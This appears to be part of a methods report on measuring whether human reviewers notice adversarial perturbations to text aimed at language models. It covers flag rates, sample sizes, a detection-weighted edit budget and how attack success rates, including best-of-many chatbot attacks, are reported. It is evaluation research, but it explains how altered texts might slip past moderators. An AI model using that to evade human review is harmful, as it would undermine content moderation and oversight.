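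No attack could meet a limit of zero flags, because readers flag unaltered texts too. Dyrmishi and colleagues say attacks should aim for 21.43 percent, the rate at which readers flagged their unaltered reviews. A lower limit would reject perturbations that look as natural as ordinary writing.

The rate for altered texts also means little on its own because it depends on what counts as a flag. The attacks that Tonni and colleagues tested would pass a 30 percent ceiling if only the two most suspicious ratings count as flags (27 percent), but fail if every rating above the lowest counts (71 percent). Under both rules, reviewers flagged altered texts 10 percentage points more often than the originals.

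The excess still depends somewhat on how cautious the readers are. Dyrmishi's participants had an excess of 39 points, but equally able readers who flagged only 1 percent of clean texts would have an excess of about 9. The same attack would then pass a 10-point margin only because the readers rarely flagged anything. Sensitivity, or $d'$, is meant to measure how well readers tell altered texts from clean ones regardless of how cautious they are, and it is 1.05 in both cases.

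The table shows how much sensitivity a 5-point margin tolerates.

| Clean texts flagged | Altered texts flagged, at the limit | $d'$ at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 21.43% | 26.43% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.36 |
| 1% | 6% | 0.77 |

For readers who flag 1 percent of clean texts, the team would need a margin of about half a percentage point to be as strict as with Dyrmishi's participants. It should therefore base the margin on the false-alarm rate, or limit $d'$ itself. If the rarity of altered texts mostly changes how cautious readers are, as rarity did in the picture searches, the team could also use $d'$ from a test in which half the texts are altered to roughly predict detection in a real queue. None of these experiments tested whether this works for reading.

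### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose 20 people each read one altered text and none of them notices the change. The true detection rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because 20 readers would all miss such a change about once in 20 tries ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. After $n$ independent observations without an event, the highest rate compatible with the result at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

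$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With no detections in $n = 20$ judgements and $\alpha = 0.05$, the upper limit on the detection rate is 13.9 percent. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent takes 59 judgements without a detection. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives $3/n$ as an approximation of the limit.

This limit suits a test in which readers must point to the altered spot, where guesses rarely succeed, better than one that only asks whether a text was tampered with. If readers flag 21 percent of clean texts, the chance that they flag none of 20 clean texts is less than 1 percent. So if nobody flags any of 20 altered texts, these readers are most likely unusually reluctant to flag anything, and the team needs their rate on clean texts to check.

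Comparing the two rates takes far more judgements. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out equal rates, and a small study can easily fail to rule them out. If readers flag 8 of 20 altered texts and 4 of 20 clean ones, the difference is not statistically significant, yet the excess is 20 percentage points. The team needs a *non-inferiority* test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Julious and Campbell's *Tutorial in Biostatistics* treats this as a separate design from a superiority trial. Here the team starts by assuming that the excess is at least as large as the margin, and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption.

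Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, gives a formula for the number of observations per group. If readers flag a share $a$ of altered texts and $c$ of clean ones, and the margin is $m$, it becomes

$$n = (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{a(1-a) + c(1-c)}{(m - (a - c))^2}$$

The numerator measures how much individual judgements vary, and the denominator is the distance between the true excess and the margin. Using 1.645 limits to 5 percent the risk of passing an attack whose excess equals the margin. Using 0.842 gives an attack with no excess an 80 percent chance of passing.

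If both rates are 21.43 percent and the margin is 5 points, $n$ is 833 judgements of altered texts and 833 of clean ones. The upper confidence limit is then about 3.3 points above the measured excess, so an attack passes if its measured excess is below about 1.7 points. Doubling the margin to 10 points reduces $n$ to 209 per group. But if the attack's true excess is 2 points, showing that it is below 5 points requires about 2,400 judgements per group.

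Dyrmishi and colleagues collected 1,656 judgements of altered texts, enough for one comparison against a 5-point margin. They had only 88 to 233 judgements for each of their nine attacks, too few to test any attack against that margin.

The test need not be prohibitively expensive. Tonni and colleagues paid 13 US cents per judgement, and each judgement took about a minute. At those rates, 1,666 judgements would cost about $217 and take 28 hours, though moderators or lawyers would charge more than crowd workers. A more realistic test, with one altered text in 20, would need about 439 judgements of altered texts and 8,341 of clean ones, or 146 hours of reading, if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

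### Several judgements by one reader

All these numbers assume independent judgements. If one moderator made all 833, the team would learn a great deal about her and little about her colleagues. When separate groups of people read the altered and the clean texts and each person makes $k$ judgements, statisticians multiply the required number by

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 833 becomes about 1,583.

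The correction can be smaller if every reviewer reads both altered and unaltered texts, because a suspicious reviewer flags more of both, and much of that effect cancels out when the two rates are compared. Differences in how well reviewers spot alterations do not cancel out. Judgements of the same text are also correlated, so a test with many reviewers but only ten texts provides little evidence about the attack's other output.

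The significance test in Dyrmishi's survey appears to treat every judgement as independent, since the published result follows from the plain counts. This assumption makes no difference to the conclusion with an excess of 39 points, but it could easily decide the outcome when the margin is 5 points.

### A budget weighted by detection rates

Attack software may try thousands of changes, far too many to show to readers. The team could instead measure how often readers notice each kind of change and use that rate to decide how much each kind counts toward a limit. The limit below illustrates this idea with invented rates and is not a published method.

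If readers notice change $i$ with probability $p_i$, and each change is noticed or missed independently of the others, the chance that a reader notices at least one is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If a reviewer notices each change independently with probability $p_i$, the chance of missing every change is the product of the $1-p_i$ terms. Suppose the team sets a ceiling of 20 percent on the chance that a reviewer notices at least one change. Two changes with $p = 0.1$ are allowed, because $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9$ is 19 percent, but a single change with $p = 0.4$ exceeds the ceiling. Adding is easier than multiplying in software, so each change can instead get a score of $-\ln(1-p_i)$, with a limit of $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.223, on the total.

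| Chance that a reader notices the change | Cost | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any number |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.511 | None |

If the detection rates are right, this budget avoids both errors of an edit count. A hundred invisible characters use none of it, and one glaring misspelling exceeds it. But a ceiling of 20 percent is strict. Adults in the proofreading experiments caught at least about a third of each kind of visible error, so at those rates even one visible error would exceed the limit. Working reviewers probably notice fewer, so the team has to measure the rates under its own conditions.

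The detection rate for a single kind of change also varies with the word changed. Readers of the Gore biography caught fewer misspellings in predictable words, and an average rate would not show this difference. If the limit relied on that average, attack software would tend to pick the places where it is most wrong.

### What happens when a reader becomes alert

The formula assumes that noticing one change does not affect the chance of noticing another, but a reader who notices one odd word may start looking for others. If she becomes alert only after noticing something, her chance of missing both changes is unaffected, so her chance of noticing at least one of the two is still 19 percent.

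If a reviewer reports a text only when she finds two typos, her reporting rate depends heavily on whether noticing one makes her more likely to notice the other. Suppose a text has two typos and she has a 10 percent chance of noticing each. If the chances are independent, she notices both 1 percent of the time. If noticing the first raises her chance of noticing the second to 50 percent, she notices both 5 percent of the time.

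Alertness can also carry over to the next text. If finding a change raises the moderator's detection rate from 0.1 to 0.3 per change, a later text with two changes has a 51 percent chance of exposure, not the 19 percent the team expected when it set the budget. The picture searches provide some evidence of this. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a burst of frequent targets, with feedback, left people readier to report targets when they became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this was the only one of seven remedies that helped people find more rare targets, and that it also raised false alarms. An alert moderator would probably flag more clean posts too, so the team needs to measure the baseline again when she is alert.

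Differences between readers have the opposite effect, making the formula overestimate the chance of detection. Suppose half the reviewers notice each change with probability 0.2 and the other half never notice any. The average is 0.1, so for ten changes the formula gives a 65 percent chance that a reviewer notices something. The true chance is 45 percent, because half the reviewers miss everything. Since the budget can be too lenient or too strict, the team should use it only to choose candidates, then test whole altered texts on new readers.

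### Checks that need fewer readers

The easiest check is to compare screenshots of the original and altered text. If they match exactly, the team can skip the survey for that change, unless its reviewers search or copy the text. The comparison can't show whether reviewers would notice a visible change.

Once people have rated the training texts, a trained predictor of suspicion can score new texts with almost no extra effort. But the predictor that Tonni and colleagues built was trained only on film reviews and failed to account for most of the variation in readers' ratings. An attack that searches for texts with low predicted suspicion will also find texts that the predictor scores wrongly, so a low score is weaker evidence that readers won't be suspicious when the text comes from such a search.

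People can also filter a finished set of altered texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Adversarial GLUE*, applying 14 attack methods to GLUE, a collection of language tests such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Software kept only the texts that fooled all three of the models used to build them and had no more than 15 percent of their words changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, after correctly labelling at least 85 percent of a set of practice examples. A text stayed in the set only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

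In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), annotators rejected more than half of the altered texts they read. Wang and colleagues report that about 90 percent of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their own breakdown does not support this. Software had removed 60 to 80 percent of the texts before anyone read them, often because they did not fool the other models. Of every 100 texts, software removed roughly 70, another 10 were dropped because the annotators disagreed, and 8 because the label had changed. The appendix shows that in one of the tests, an average of 9 percent of the texts produced by word-level attacks were dropped because of disagreement.

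The filter also doesn't suit a reviewer who monitors a channel, because annotators judged what label the text deserved, not whether it looked altered. Wang and colleagues knowingly kept typos because annotators could still agree on the label, and the typo attack TextBugger did best of all. Some additions skipped the human filter because they could not change the label, including one that appends "and true is true" to a sentence five times, which no reviewer would overlook.

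*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which studies Tibetan script, comes closer to measuring appearance. Annotators see each altered text beside its original and rate its acceptability from 1 to 5, based on both look and meaning. The text is kept only if every annotator gives it a 4 or 5, so the rule becomes stricter as annotators are added. If each annotator independently accepts a text with probability 0.8, it passes three annotators 51 percent of the time and five only 33 percent. Unlike these annotators, a reviewer has no original to compare the text with.

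A team could keep the five readers, ask them whether each text has been tampered with, and use the share who flag it, as Morris and colleagues propose. The cutoff has to allow for false alarms. If the readers judge independently at Dyrmishi's average rates, rejecting a text when any of the five flags it would discard 70 percent of clean texts. Rejecting it when at least three do would discard 7 percent of clean texts and 69 percent of altered ones. Some altered texts would pass by chance, so the team should use new readers to measure how much more often the remaining altered texts are flagged than clean ones.

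| Check | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching screenshots | Access to the reviewers' software | All visible changes |
| Trained predictor | Thousands of ratings to train it | Most of the variation between ratings |
| Filtering by label | Five trained readers per text | Whether the text looks altered |
| Filtering by suspicion | Five readers per text, plus clean texts | Texts that survive by luck |

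### What to report beside the success rate

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the limits placed on the attack. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than had been reported for an earlier attack that uses a genetic search, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity of only 0.5, while the earlier attack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both, the genetic search succeeded more often.

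The number of attempts can distort a comparison just as badly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a paper that reported 89 percent success for one attack on a chatbot and 31 percent for another. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. By the formula from the reader-weighted budget, a request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. An attacker who can send a reviewer many variants gains in the same way, until the reviewer becomes alert or blocks him.

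Whoever or whatever decides that an attack succeeded also makes mistakes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge has hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the reported rate will on average be

$$H\alpha + F(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail on half the attacks and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on both. The reported failure rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack. Separate rates matter for altered text because strings of odd characters can produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

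The report must also include the reviewers' results if the perturbation has to go unnoticed by a person. The table shows what such a report might contain, using invented figures.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Readers and task | 160 moderators, who report any sign of tampering |
| Display and time | The company's moderation page, 10 seconds a post |
| Share of altered texts | Half, without telling the readers |
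| Attempts per post | One |
| Model fooled and original label kept | 300 of 500 posts |
| Flagged | 40% of those 300, 20% of clean posts |
| Model fooled, label kept and not flagged | 180 of 500 posts, on average |

The last row is the attack's success rate against the model and a reviewer together, which is 36 percent, compared with 60 percent against the model alone. The flag rate has to come from the texts that fooled the model. A rate measured on all the attack's output could be too low, because heavier alterations may both fool the model more often and be easier for readers to notice. The excess of 20 points and its confidence limit belong in the report too, because the 36 percent would also fall if the moderators flagged more of all texts, altered or not.

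Chouldechova and colleagues found that others can rarely correct a misleading success rate unless the researchers kept detailed records. For a reader test, those records are the individual judgements, each labelled with its reader, text and version. Another team can use them to apply a different cutoff or margin, or to account for repeated judgements by the same person, without running a new survey.
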